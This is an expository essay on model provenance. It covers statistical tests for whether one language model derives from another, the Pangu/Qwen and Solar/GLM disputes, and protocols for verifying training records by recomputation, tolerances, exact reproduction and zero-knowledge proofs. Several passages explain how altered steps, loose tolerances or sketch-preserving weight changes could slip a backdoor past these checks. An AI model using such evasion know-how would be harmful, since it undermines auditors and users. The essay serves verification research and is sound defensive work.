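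This symmetry also provides a good test for shared ancestry. Developers normally draw the initial weights of every neuron in a layer from the same distribution, so every ordering is equally likely at the start. Common training methods then treat all the neurons alike, so swapping two neurons before training would produce the same final network with those two swapped. Each neuron's position therefore depends only on chance in the initial draw. If two models come from separate draws, the seventh neuron of one is no more likely to resemble the seventh neuron of the other than to resemble any other neuron in the same layer. In a fine-tuned copy, the seventh neuron usually does resemble the parent's seventh neuron, because fine-tuning starts from the parent's neurons and leaves them in place.

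### A test on the weights

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this reasoning into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Their null hypothesis, the assumption to be rejected, is that the two models came from independent random initial weights. For each neuron in one model, they measure how similar its incoming weights are to those of every neuron in the same layer of the other model. They then pair the neurons one to one to maximize total similarity.

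The test statistic measures how closely this pairing follows the original order. It is Spearman's rank correlation,

$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

where $h$ is the number of neurons in the layer and $d_i$ is the difference in position between neuron $i$ and its partner. If every neuron pairs with the one in the same position, $r$ is 1. For unrelated models it should be close to 0.

Suppose a layer has five neurons. The first three pair with their counterparts, but the fourth pairs with the fifth and the fifth with the fourth. The squared differences in position add up to 2, so the correlation is $r = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. If the models are unrelated, all 120 possible pairings are equally likely, and only five give a correlation of 0.9 or more: the perfect pairing and the four that swap two neighbours. The p-value, which is the probability of a correlation at least this high if the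 models are unrelated, is 5/120, or about 0.04. This is weak evidence, but real layers have thousands of neurons and can give much stronger evidence. Each layer also provides separate evidence, because the order of its neurons doesn't depend on the order in other layers if the models are unrelated, and the test combines the layers into a single p-value.

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 public models with the same design as Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama models. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related according to public documentation. The test gave negligible p-values for all 69, many too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, was trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was not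 independent of Llama 2.

A test like this would be useless if models trained on the same data also looked related. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained two OLMo models on the same dataset, changing only the initial weights and the data order. They compared the pair with four tests at four points in training. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is not unusual among that many results. Tests of this kind mainly detect a common starting point, and *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) supports this conclusion with another kind of fingerprint. Small models kept the fingerprint of their random initial weights through training on about 10 billion tokens, and training from a different seed on the same data in the same order did not reproduce it.

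The p-values are exact only under certain conditions, including that training treats the neurons alike. Only one of the two models has to meet this condition, so a developer who knows how their own model was made can trust a positive result without trusting the maker of the other model. A negative result is less reliable, because someone can disguise a copy by changing its weights without changing its behaviour.

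Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for such cases. In many language models, each hidden neuron has two sets of incoming weights, and reordering the neurons moves both sets together. The test pairs the neurons of two models twice, using the activity produced by a different set of weights each time, and checks whether the two pairings agree. It works even if the models have different designs. It has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread out much as real p-values would be. The results for all the related pairs were almost zero. The test still detected the relationship after the researchers replaced individual layers and retrained them from scratch.

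The second test can also show which parts of one model came from which parts of another. Meta had said that it made two small Llama 3.2 models by cutting down the larger Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues identified which layers of the larger model had probably supplied each layer of the smaller ones. They could also match individual neurons where Meta had reduced a layer from 14,336 neurons to 8,192.

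### A test that needs only outputs

Many companies offer access to a model without releasing its weights, but an investigator can still look for traces of its training data. The later datum had more influence in the one-weight network, and language models likewise tend to remember text they saw late in training better than earlier text. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use this tendency to test whether a suspect model derives from a developer's own. The name comes from palimpsests, parchments that people erased and wrote on again.

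The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the developer's training run. The developer takes a random sample of the texts from that run and records each text's position in the training order and the probability that the suspect model assigns to it. The test statistic is the rank correlation between position and probability. Because the developer shuffled the texts at random, the test gives an exact p-value, and an unrelated model should show no correlation even if it trained on the same texts in another order.

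The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. With 78,000 texts, a correlation of 0.02 would have a p-value of about 1 in 90 million. Much of the noise arises because some texts are easier to predict than others. Comparing the suspect model's probabilities with those from an unrelated model removes some of this variation and cuts the number of queries needed about tenfold.

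Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models, with 1 to 12 billion weights each, that other developers had derived from Pythia and OLMo models. They used about 100,000 tokens of queries for each Pythia derivative and 5 million for each OLMo derivative. In all but six cases the p-value was at most about $10^{-8}$. Three of the weakest results came from small Pythia derivatives whose further training had badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text. The test also strongly suggests that the documentation for pythia-2.8b-deduped, a popular research model, is wrong. The model was supposed to have been trained on a version of its dataset without duplicates, but its probabilities matched the order of the original dataset with a p-value of $10^{-60}$.

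The main drawback is that whoever runs the test needs the original model's training data in the order it was used. Developers can run the test privately, but many are reluctant to publish their data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles. A match also does not verify the rest of the training record. Liu and Sharma point out that a model can show traces of the declared data and still have trained on undeclared data.

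Other output tests need no training data. One, by Nikolic and colleagues, compares the next words that two models predict and uses models known to be unrelated as a baseline. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, tried it on 160 related pairs and 2,400 unrelated controls. Its precision was 99.32% and its recall 91.25%, which means it found 146 of the related pairs and wrongly flagged one control. That is a good result for a screening test, but Kuditipudi and colleagues warn that similar training data can make unrelated models behave more alike than a model and its descendant. In a separate comparison by Zhu and colleagues, for example, the original Llama's outputs were closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama's were, although CodeLlama derives from Llama 2 and the first two Llama generations came from separate initial weights.

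### Which model came first

Knowing that two models are related does not show which is the parent. Most similarity measures give the same value in both directions, and Zhu and colleagues' tests cannot distinguish a parent and child from two children of the same parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the direction matters. A company that claims rights over a derived model has to show that its own model came first, and fine-tuning can pass a security flaw from parent to child but not from child to parent.

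An early method for identifying which of two related models is the parent, in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), links models whose weights are close together. It then uses how often extreme values occur among the weights to decide which model in each linked pair is the parent. Li and colleagues instead compare the two models with a third from the same family, which they call a witness. If each model had only two weights, it could be plotted as a point with those weights as coordinates. Suppose the parent is at (0, 0), and two separately fine-tuned children are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the second child serving as the witness. From the parent, the children lie in perpendicular directions, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. From the first child, the parent and the witness are 45 degrees apart, so the cosine is 0.71. The test therefore picks the model with the lower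 cosine as the parent.

This rule gave the right direction in 95.3% of decisions on 176 language models from 16 families. The family trees used to check the rule came from developers' declarations on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so some of them may be wrong.

The rule can fail if the third model is a descendant of the child instead of a sibling. For example, if the parent is at (0, 0), the child at (1, 0) and the grandchild at (1, 1), the angle is 90 degrees at the child and 45 degrees at the parent, so the rule wrongly picks the child. It picks the model in the middle, which is the parent only if the other two branch from it. For chains of successive fine-tuning, Li and colleagues assume that the investigator already knows the base model, and with that information they recovered the order of all five chains they tested. The rule can also fail with a sibling that has moved much further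 from the parent than the child has. If the sibling has moved ten times as far, the rule gives the wrong answer once the cosine between the two children's updates exceeds 0.05.

Ogawa and colleagues infer which of two models was fine-tuned from the other without using the weights. Suppose one model is fine-tuned on legal questions, and a second starts from that model and trains on medical questions. The first should have improved only on the legal training examples, while the second should have improved on the medical examples and kept much of the legal improvement. This difference suggests which model is the child. The researchers built 25 family trees from three base models and seven tasks. Given the examples used for fine-tuning, their method found the right parent for 74% of the models, compared with about 17% for random guessing in a tree of seven. However, the investigator must have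 every model in the tree and know all the tasks that its developers might have used.

### Heavy retraining, merging and distillation

More training makes ancestry harder to detect, but how much harder depends on the test. Kuditipudi and colleagues looked for traces of the order in which two OLMo models first saw their training data. One model had trained on another 544 billion tokens after that first pass, and they needed 64 million tokens of queries to get a p-value below $10^{-10}$. The other had trained on a further 2.3 trillion tokens, and they used 256 million tokens of queries to get a p-value below $10^{-4}$.

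A cheaper output test can miss a model's origin entirely. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models by the distribution of their single-token answers. In a trial with 165 models available online, it accepted 7.3% of false identity claims when set to reject 7.3% of true ones. One of Nvidia's Nemotron models, openly built on Llama 3.3, came out closer to Alibaba's Qwen models than to any Llama model.

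Merging creates a different difficulty, because a merged model has more than one parent and a family tree allows only one, so Ogawa and colleagues leave merging out. An investigator may still be able to trace individual parts. Zhu and colleagues compared Mistral-7B with StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a hybrid that reuses some of Mistral's layers, and found evidence of sharing in particular components, including some that handle attention between words. But when a developer averages whole models, no component belongs to one parent alone. Kuditipudi and colleagues included some averaged models among their derivatives, but the models being averaged had all been fine-tuned from the same base.

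Tests on weights miss distillation when the student starts from its own random weights, because Zhu and colleagues' definition counts such a student as independent, however much of its behaviour comes from its teacher. Tests on behaviour may detect a resemblance but cannot easily identify its cause. In an analysis by Cisco, Qwen models made up 14.9% of the catalogue but 20.4% of the nearest neighbours of Nemotron models that Nvidia had built on its own base. Cisco cautions that shared data, teachers or designs can also produce such similarities, and that its results do not reconstruct the causal history of training.

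### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

A public argument over a Chinese model in 2025 showed how hard it is to interpret a similarity score without a reliable baseline. On June 30, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts (the experts) for each token. On July 4, a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), claims that Huawei "upcycled" the Qwen model, meaning it converted an ordinary network into a mixture of experts and continued training it.

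Yoon and colleagues measured how widely the weights vary in four kinds of attention matrices in each layer, then compared models by how this spread changes from the first layer to the last. The average correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B was 0.927. Most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, although some within the Qwen family reached 0.9. As a check, the group applied the method to a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from one of its own models, and again found strong similarities.

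According to a copy of the group's deleted repository, re-uploaded by the user sweetsky123, the group later reported similar patterns in three sets of bias values, which most open models no longer use but Qwen2.5 does. The group conceded that one or two such overlaps could be coincidences, but argued that Pangu has too many. It also mentioned messages from supposed whistleblowers at Huawei, whose identities it could not confirm. Critics had another clue because, according to TMTPost, Huawei's published code contained a copyright notice naming the Qwen team.

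Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab rejected the accusation on July 5, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips. It acknowledged using some open-source code but said it had respected the licences and marked the code properly, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. That would explain the copyright notice, since a team can reuse another team's code without using its weights.

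The correlation between models in how the spread of weights changes with depth is weaker evidence of a shared origin than it looks. Two sequences can correlate strongly just because both rise. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10, 11, 13, 14, 18 have a correlation of 0.96. If the spread of weights tends to change with depth in a similar way across models, high scores will be common even among unrelated ones. The comparison included only twelve models, which is too few to show how often this happens.

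Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, later tested the statistic as part of a study of more than 110 model pairs. Models with a shared base scored high. But the scores of unrelated models overlapped considerably with those of different-sized models from the same series, so a high score might reflect a similar design or training recipe instead of copied weights. Other similarity measures have the same weakness. *FNF* (2026) reports that CKA, a popular measure, gives consistently high scores even to clearly unrelated models.

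The many similarities between Pangu and Qwen justify suspicion, but they are not proof, because comparing models this way has no known error rate. A test that matches individual neurons would be more informative, because a similar training recipe would not normally produce the same neurons in the same places. Huawei could also have supported its denial with a training record that outsiders could check.

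The South Korean company Upstage did release such a record in a similar dispute in January 2026. Ko, the head of the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. This would have broken the rules of a government project that required models built from scratch. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko's evidence was a 96.8% similarity in certain weights that rescale the signals inside each layer.

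Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* later explained why that number could mislead. In many language models, these weights are mostly positive and close together, which raises their cosine similarity. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99. After subtracting the average from each list, the similarity is −1 because the two patterns are opposite. Upstage had already answered the accusation within a day by disclosing the model's training record at a public session in Seoul. Yoo (2026) reported in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that the dispute had ended by January 6 with a public apology and technical verification.

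## Checking recorded training by recomputation

A training record like the one Upstage disclosed is worth little unless outsiders can test it, because a developer who copied a model could also invent an account of training it. The most direct way to test whether the training happened is to rerun some of the recorded steps. A verifier needs the record, the training rule and a computer to do this, but doesn't need to know what any of the weights do.

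### Proof-of-learning

Hengrui Jia and colleagues turned this idea into a protocol in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). During training, the developer saves checkpoints and records which data went into the steps between them. The record also includes signatures of the data, so that a verifier can detect whether the data have been swapped, and the settings needed to repeat the steps, such as the network's architecture, loss and optimizer. The verifier later picks some segments of training between successive checkpoints. For each one, it loads the first checkpoint, repeats the steps and compares the result with the second checkpoint.

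Suppose the record of the one-weight network lists the weights 0, 1 and 2.5 and the data 2 and 4. To check the second segment, the verifier starts from 1 and applies the datum 4:

$$1+0.5\,(4-1)=2.5$$

This matches the record. If the developer had secretly trained on 6 instead of 4, the weight would have ended at 3.5 and the check would have failed. The verifier can check the second segment without checking the first, so several people can check different parts of a long run at the same time.

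Each segment must also start where the previous one ended. A step from 0 to 1 on the datum 2 is valid, and so is a step from 2 to 3 on the datum 4, but no run contains one directly after the other. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking outsourced fine-tuning, uses each saved state as both the end of one segment and the start of the next. The first state must match the declared starting model, and the last must match the delivered model.

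### Commitments and random checks

A developer who knew which segments the verifier would check could correct those and leave the rest false, so the developer has to commit to the whole record before learning which segments will be checked. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash, so publishing the hash of a checkpoint fixes its contents without revealing them.

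A long run has too many checkpoints for the developer to publish every hash conveniently. The developer can instead hash the checkpoints, join the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and continue until only one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and publishing its final hash, the root, commits the developer to every checkpoint in the tree. With eight checkpoints, the developer can later prove that one of them was in the tree by revealing it along with three hashes. With a million checkpoints, 20 hashes are enough.

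Segments must be chosen after the commitment. Su and colleagues compute the choice from the published commitments and a public random value that does not exist until later, such as the hash of a future blockchain block. According to *SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025), the verifier in the original proof-of-learning rechecked the steps that had changed the weights most, whereas later work selects segments at random.

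Random selection makes it possible to calculate how likely a verifier is to catch a false record. Suppose that a share $s$ of the segments is false and that any false segment fails when somebody checks it. One random check misses the false segments with probability $1-s$, and $k$ independent checks all miss them with probability $(1-s)^k$. The probability of detection is therefore

$$P=1-(1-s)^k$$

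To catch a cheat with 99% probability, the verifier needs to check $k$ segments, where $k$ is the smallest number for which $(1-s)^k$ is at most 0.01 and $s$ is the fraction of segments that are false. That takes 44 checks if a tenth of the segments are false, 459 if one in a hundred is, and 4,603 if one in a thousand is.

These numbers don't depend on the length of the run. A developer who skips a tenth of the training to save money will probably fail 44 random checks, whether the record has a thousand segments or a million. (In a short run the verifier needs slightly fewer, because there is no reason to check the same segment twice.)

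The formula gives a much lower chance of detection when someone has altered only a few steps. If one segment out of $N$ is false, checking $k$ different segments at random finds it with probability $k/N$, so a 99% chance of finding it requires repeating 99% of the run. Longer segments do not help, because the probability still equals the share of the training that the verifier repeats. Yet a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Random checks are therefore poor at catching a saboteur who does nearly all of the training honestly, though they work well against developers who avoid work.

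### Rounding errors and tolerances

The derivation assumed that honest segments pass and false ones fail. But an honest segment may not reproduce exactly, because computers round the results of most calculations, and the order of the calculations can then affect the answer. Suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, the first sum is 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

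Real processors keep more digits but have the same problem. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that a graphics processor may split a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the parts in an order specific to that hardware. Some chips calculate $a\times b+c$ with one rounding and others with two. Chips also differ in whether they treat extremely small numbers as zero and in which random numbers they generate from the same seed. Many training frameworks have a "deterministic" mode, but this only makes a calculation repeatable on the same machine, so a verifier with a different chip may still get a different answer.

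Such differences are tiny, but training can magnify them. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, a disturbance smaller than hardware noise was enough to lead training to a different solution. A verifier who repeated an entire honest run on other hardware might therefore end up with a different network. Restarting each segment from its recorded checkpoint keeps the differences from building up over the whole run.

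Some difference remains within each segment, so the verifier has to allow for it. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition for a valid proof-of-learning record, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\text{distance}\big(\theta_{i+1},\,\hat\theta_{i+1}\big)\le\delta$$

where $\theta_{i+1}$ is the recorded state, $\hat\theta_{i+1}$ is the recomputed one and $\delta$ is the tolerance. If the tolerance is too small, the verifier will reject honest developers. If it is too large, false segments will pass, and the detection formula no longer holds.

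Forged records have passed some earlier schemes. Cao and colleagues report that one research team concluded that robust proof-of-learning is impossible without a better understanding of deep learning. Of all the objections to recomputation, this one is closest to Ziesche and Yampolskiy's doubt, because it makes verification depend on understanding. The objection is weaker if verifiers can set a safe tolerance by experiment, or do without one.

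### SciCheck

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) sets the tolerance from the verifier's own training run. The developer publishes a blueprint with the data, layout and settings before training starts. The verifier trains a reference model under the same blueprint, repeats segments of that run to see how closely they reproduce, and sets the tolerance well above the largest error. To check the developer's run, the verifier uses a statistical model built from the reference run to test whether the reported gradients look normal, and repeats ten segments of 50 steps each as a spot-check.

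The team tested SciCheck on three small networks, each with between 100,000 and 500,000 weights. One classified particle-physics data, one classified pictures of cats and dogs, and one compressed and reconstructed handwritten digits. The cheating runs used tampered gradients, corrupted data, or copied statistics that filled the gap where part of the training had been left out. The team measured performance with F1, which combines the share of cheating runs that a system rejects with the share of its rejections that are correct. A perfect system scores 1, and one that rejected every run in this experiment would have scored 0.40. SciCheck scored 0.966, 0.906 and 0.976 on the three tasks. It rejected 4.4% of the honest runs on the cat and dog pictures and none on the other two tasks.

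The only cheating runs that passed were those whose records included training that never happened. When a tenth of the recorded training was missing, between 31% and 47% of runs passed, depending on the network. The formula predicts 35% for ten checks. Neither the statistical model nor two alternatives could distinguish these runs from honest ones much better than chance.

Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because the reference run is a full training run. The spot-check took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. On its own, it was as accurate as the whole system on two of the networks and slightly more accurate on the third. The compute-heavy statistical judge therefore did not improve accuracy for the kinds of cheating tested, though the verifier would still need to do some honest training to set the tolerance.

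On the pet pictures, SciCheck's tolerance for error in a segment ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 times the distance the weights moved. In the one-weight example, the step from 1 to 2.5 covers a distance of 1.5, so with a tolerance of 0.84 any recorded weight between 1.24 and 3.76 would pass. A check that loose can still detect that a segment of training never took place, but it may miss a subtle change. Nguyen and colleagues did not test SciCheck against records forged to pass recomputation. They also leave it to a full implementation to check that successive segments join up.

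### OVIG

Su and colleagues designed OVIG to make the tolerance harder to exploit. It compares gradients instead of weights, and examines how the differences are distributed across the gradient instead of combining them into a single distance. Suppose an honest rerun differs by 0.001 in each of a million places. The usual distance, the square root of the summed squares, is then 1. If somebody also changes one place by 0.5, the distance rises only to 1.12, which could easily fall within the tolerance. But the largest single difference is now 500 times what it was, which a check on the whole distribution would detect.

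To measure how much honest runs vary, the team repeated the same training steps on ten types of graphics processor, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. They did this for two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. The largest model, Qwen3-4B, has 4 billion weights, but most of the tests on it trained and checked only about 25 million of them. With the training settings held fixed, limits found in the first 100 steps rejected fewer than 0.5% of later honest steps. Limits from one dataset rejected 1.1% of honest segments on another.

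OVIG caught every instance of four common kinds of deviation in the segments it checked, including skipped data and undeclared low-precision arithmetic. In a harder test, the provider knew the rule and deviated only as far as it permitted. On Qwen3-4B, with 2,000 steps between saved states, this provider could change all the targeted predictions without failing a check on the distance between weights, but could change none without failing OVIG. These results weaken the case for the pessimistic conclusion about proof-of-learning, but they are experimental, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that the deviation limits they used may not hold after a substantial change to the model, hardware or training method.

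Saving fewer states also reduces the storage the system needs. Su and colleagues calculate that, for a run of a million steps, saving a state every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduces storage from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB. If a committee of five then repeats 5% of the segments, the total computation is 14.3% more than for unverified training, not counting the initial measurement of honest variation.

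The run in this example has 500 segments, and the committee repeats 25 of them, so it has only a 5% chance of finding a single altered one. To compensate, OVIG requires the provider to put down a deposit and lose some or all of it if any segment fails. According to OVIG's formula, deterring a provider from altering one segment requires a penalty of about 21 times what the provider stands to gain, leaving aside the fee and any savings on computation. That may work for a contractor tempted to cut costs, but a provider who expected to gain $1 million from a backdoor would have to put about $21 million at risk. The protocol also assumes that most of the committee is honest and that the provider acts out of economic self-interest. It offers no privacy, because the committee needs the data to repeat the steps.

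### Training that reproduces exactly

A verifier needs no tolerance if everyone's computer gives exactly the same result. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights this way. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every type of chip, uses one rounding convention, and calculates each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. The order of the data does not depend on how many machines take part. Anyone can therefore repeat a training step on an Nvidia or Apple graphics processor, or on an ordinary processor, and check whether the result exactly matches the published hash.

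Training this way was about five times slower than with optimized standard software, and took 29.5 days on 48 processors. One person checking the run on a single processor at the original speed would need about 22 minutes per step, and about 3.6 years for all 400 billion tokens. The team therefore proposes that many volunteers each check a few steps. If they eventually cover every step, they will catch even a single altered one, which checking only a sample can't guarantee. But this depends on enough people taking part and reporting what they find.

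Exact reproduction may soon take much less computing time. *CertiSum* (2026) presents a training method that produces identical model states on AMD and Nvidia processors, even when the work is divided among them differently, and often runs faster than training in a common 16-bit format. The method uses four-bit numbers, which have so few digits that a wider format can often hold their sum without rounding. The order of addition then makes no difference. In the example with three digits, a computer that kept four would get 1.008 in either order. The method checks whether the wider format can hold the sum exactly and switches to special exact routines when it can't.

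Large developers have their own reasons to want repeatable training, such as finding faults. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek made the training software for its V4 model deterministic from end to end. An outsider might still need the same type of chip to repeat such a run, but this is becoming less of an obstacle. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes software that reproduces the matrix multiplication of Nvidia's graphics processors on an ordinary processor. The user needs to know only which chip did the original work, and in tests on large matrices the software matched every result exactly.

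### Checking during training

Liu and Sharma's Training Witnesses moves recomputation from the verifier to a program on the developer's own machines. At every step, the program records short summaries of the model state before and after the update, along with a hash of the batch. It waits until these are recorded before drawing a random number, which gives the step a 1% chance of being repeated immediately. All of this goes into a chain of signed records, which the verifier checks instead of rerunning the training.

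The system handled models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. The reference run trained a model with 2.02 billion weights on two processors. It took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The verifier can also ask whether a certain text was in the declared data. The answer can show that a developer kept test questions out of training, which methods that look for traces of known data in a finished model cannot do.

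In return, the verifier must assume that the hash functions are secure and must have the complete initial model state. Each run gets a one-time number, and the verifier counts an aborted run as a rejection, since a dishonest developer could otherwise keep restarting until the random checks missed the false steps. The most demanding assumption is about the checking program, because it runs on a computer that the developer controls. Cryptographic proofs could in theory guarantee that the program ran correctly, but to save time Liu and Sharma use a deliberately obscured program and assume that the developer cannot forge its behaviour or tamper with it unnoticed.

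If repeating a step always exposes an invalid update, each invalid update has a 1% chance of discovery, and the detection formula becomes $1-0.99^m$, the probability of finding at least one of $m$ invalid updates. That is 63% for 100 invalid updates but under 10% for ten. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of any amount of undeclared data large enough to matter, but in their tests they spread the data evenly over the run. The same amount packed into a few steps would be much more likely to escape detection.

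A repeated step may also fail to expose an invalid update, because the system doesn't compare all the weights directly. It compares sketches, which are lists of weighted sums of the weights with fixed random coefficients. For two weights, the sketch could be the single sum $w_1+2w_2$. Changing either weight alone changes this sum, but adding 2 to $w_1$ and subtracting 1 from $w_2$ leaves it the same. In general, a change that a sketch of $l$ sums misses must affect at least $l+1$ weights. The system therefore also compares one weight chosen at random and the whole optimizer state. If someone hid a change to 1,000 of 100 million weights from the sketch without affecting the optimizer state, each random comparison would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it.

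Liu and Sharma prove a correspondingly weak guarantee for the worst case, but their experiments are more reassuring. They trained a model to change its behaviour without changing the sketch, and the sketch still detected every attempt they report. The evidence that the system is secure in practice therefore comes more from these experiments than from the proof.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

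Many developers will not show their data or weights to a verifier. A zero-knowledge proof lets them show that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. The developer first commits to the data and the model states, then writes the training step as a set of equations. For the one-weight network there is only one:

$$2w_{\text{new}}-w_{\text{old}}-y=0$$

With the recorded values, this is $5-1-4=0$. The developer proves that the committed numbers satisfy the equation without revealing the numbers to the verifier.

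A step in a real network produces an enormous number of equations, but the verifier does not have to check each one. The basic method is to multiply the left side of each equation by a random number and add the results. The total is zero if every left side is zero, and almost certainly nonzero otherwise. Practical systems use more elaborate versions, in which the verifier sends random challenges that a cheating developer cannot answer consistently. A valid proof therefore covers the entire step, and a developer who supplies one for every step cannot hide a few altered steps among them.

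*zkDL* (2023) introduced what it describes as the first zero-knowledge proof for training deep networks. The strongest recent results are for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computation because it leaves the large model fixed and trains a small addition to it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that the VeriLoRA system takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one LoRA training step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. This is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would take one processor 29 days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs, at 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues could not find the size of the model.

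Checking a proof is much faster than producing one. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports that a laptop checked the proof of one step in about 8 milliseconds and the final proof of a whole run in 181 milliseconds. Producing a proof is slow partly because the proof has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. Proving one LoRA step for a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. This fits on a single processor only because the system works through the network layer by layer. Proofs also require a different kind of arithmetic from the one AI chips are built for. The systems that Xia and colleagues measured first convert the model to whole numbers or fixed-point numbers. This avoids the differences in results between chips, but the proof then covers the converted calculation, which may differ slightly from the one that ran during training.

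Nobody has proved the complete training of a large language model this way. If proving full training steps were also a thousand times slower than running them, the 56 days of Olmo 3's development would become more than 150 years on the same cluster. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider such a proof impractical with current techniques. In their system, the developer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses test material, and the developer proves what score the model gets on it. The system can handle a model with 13 billion weights in 131 seconds, not counting some operations, but the proof does not show how the model got those weights.

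Sampling is one way to reduce the computation that proofs require. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two systems that produce proofs only for randomly chosen parts of training, which again makes a few altered steps hard to catch. It also notes that a proof can hide the data and the model, but the verifier has to know the training procedure, which many companies regard as a trade secret. A developer who has proved that a committed model came from a committed dataset can answer further questions later. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that lets auditors request calculations on the hidden data long after training has ended.

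### Verifying a step without comprehending it

Verifying a transition means checking that the declared rule, applied to the recorded inputs, produces the recorded next state. It doesn't require understanding what the change did to the network's behaviour, or why. A volunteer who repeats a step of Gensyn's model can confirm the exact values of 1.61 billion weights without knowing what any of them contributes. Ziesche and Yampolskiy are therefore wrong to infer from people's inability to explain a network that they cannot verify how one of its states led to another. People often can verify this for a recorded run, and when they cannot, the obstacles are mostly missing records, secrecy and expense.

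People who use a computer to check recorded training have still checked it, and don't merely believe the computer's result. Teller made the same argument in response to worries about the four-colour theorem. They have to trust the machine, but exact reproduction reduces that problem, because a fault or a trick would have to produce the same wrong bits on chips from several manufacturers.

Robust verification plausibly requires a better understanding of deep learning whenever a check has a tolerance, since the verifier has to know whether a deviation small enough to pass could still change the model's behaviour in some important way. So far, researchers have tried to answer this by attacking their own systems, but a cleverer attack might succeed where theirs failed. Exact reproduction or a zero-knowledge proof of every step leaves no unexplained deviation, so designing such systems takes a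 thorough understanding of computer arithmetic or cryptography, but not of what the network has learned.

Even a perfect check confirms only that the training step was carried out as declared. A record that contained Koh and Liang's invisibly altered training image would pass any of these tests, although that image changed the network's answers. An auditor can be certain which data went into the model, but working out which of them caused a given behaviour is a separate task. Donaghy and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they write that an audit cannot remove a model's biases but allows an auditor to be "absolutely certain which biases may be present".

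Recomputation also doesn't verify the choices behind the declaration. Nguyen and colleagues state that SciCheck does not verify how a scientist arrived at a blueprint, and the same is true of the other systems. For example, Gensyn's original run became unstable after about 2,000 steps. The team ruled out several possible causes before tracing the fault to how the software rounded the weights to eight-bit numbers, and then changed the training rule. Anyone can now confirm that the released model was trained with the new rule at every step, but the reason for the change is known only because the team wrote it down.

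## Tracing a behaviour to the data that caused it

Suppose a developer has a complete record of a model's training, and outsiders have confirmed it by recomputation. The model then recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, and the developer wants to know which training examples caused the answer. Searching the data for the medicine's name will find texts that resemble the answer, but the model may have got the dose from somewhere else, such as a table in another language or articles about a similar drug.

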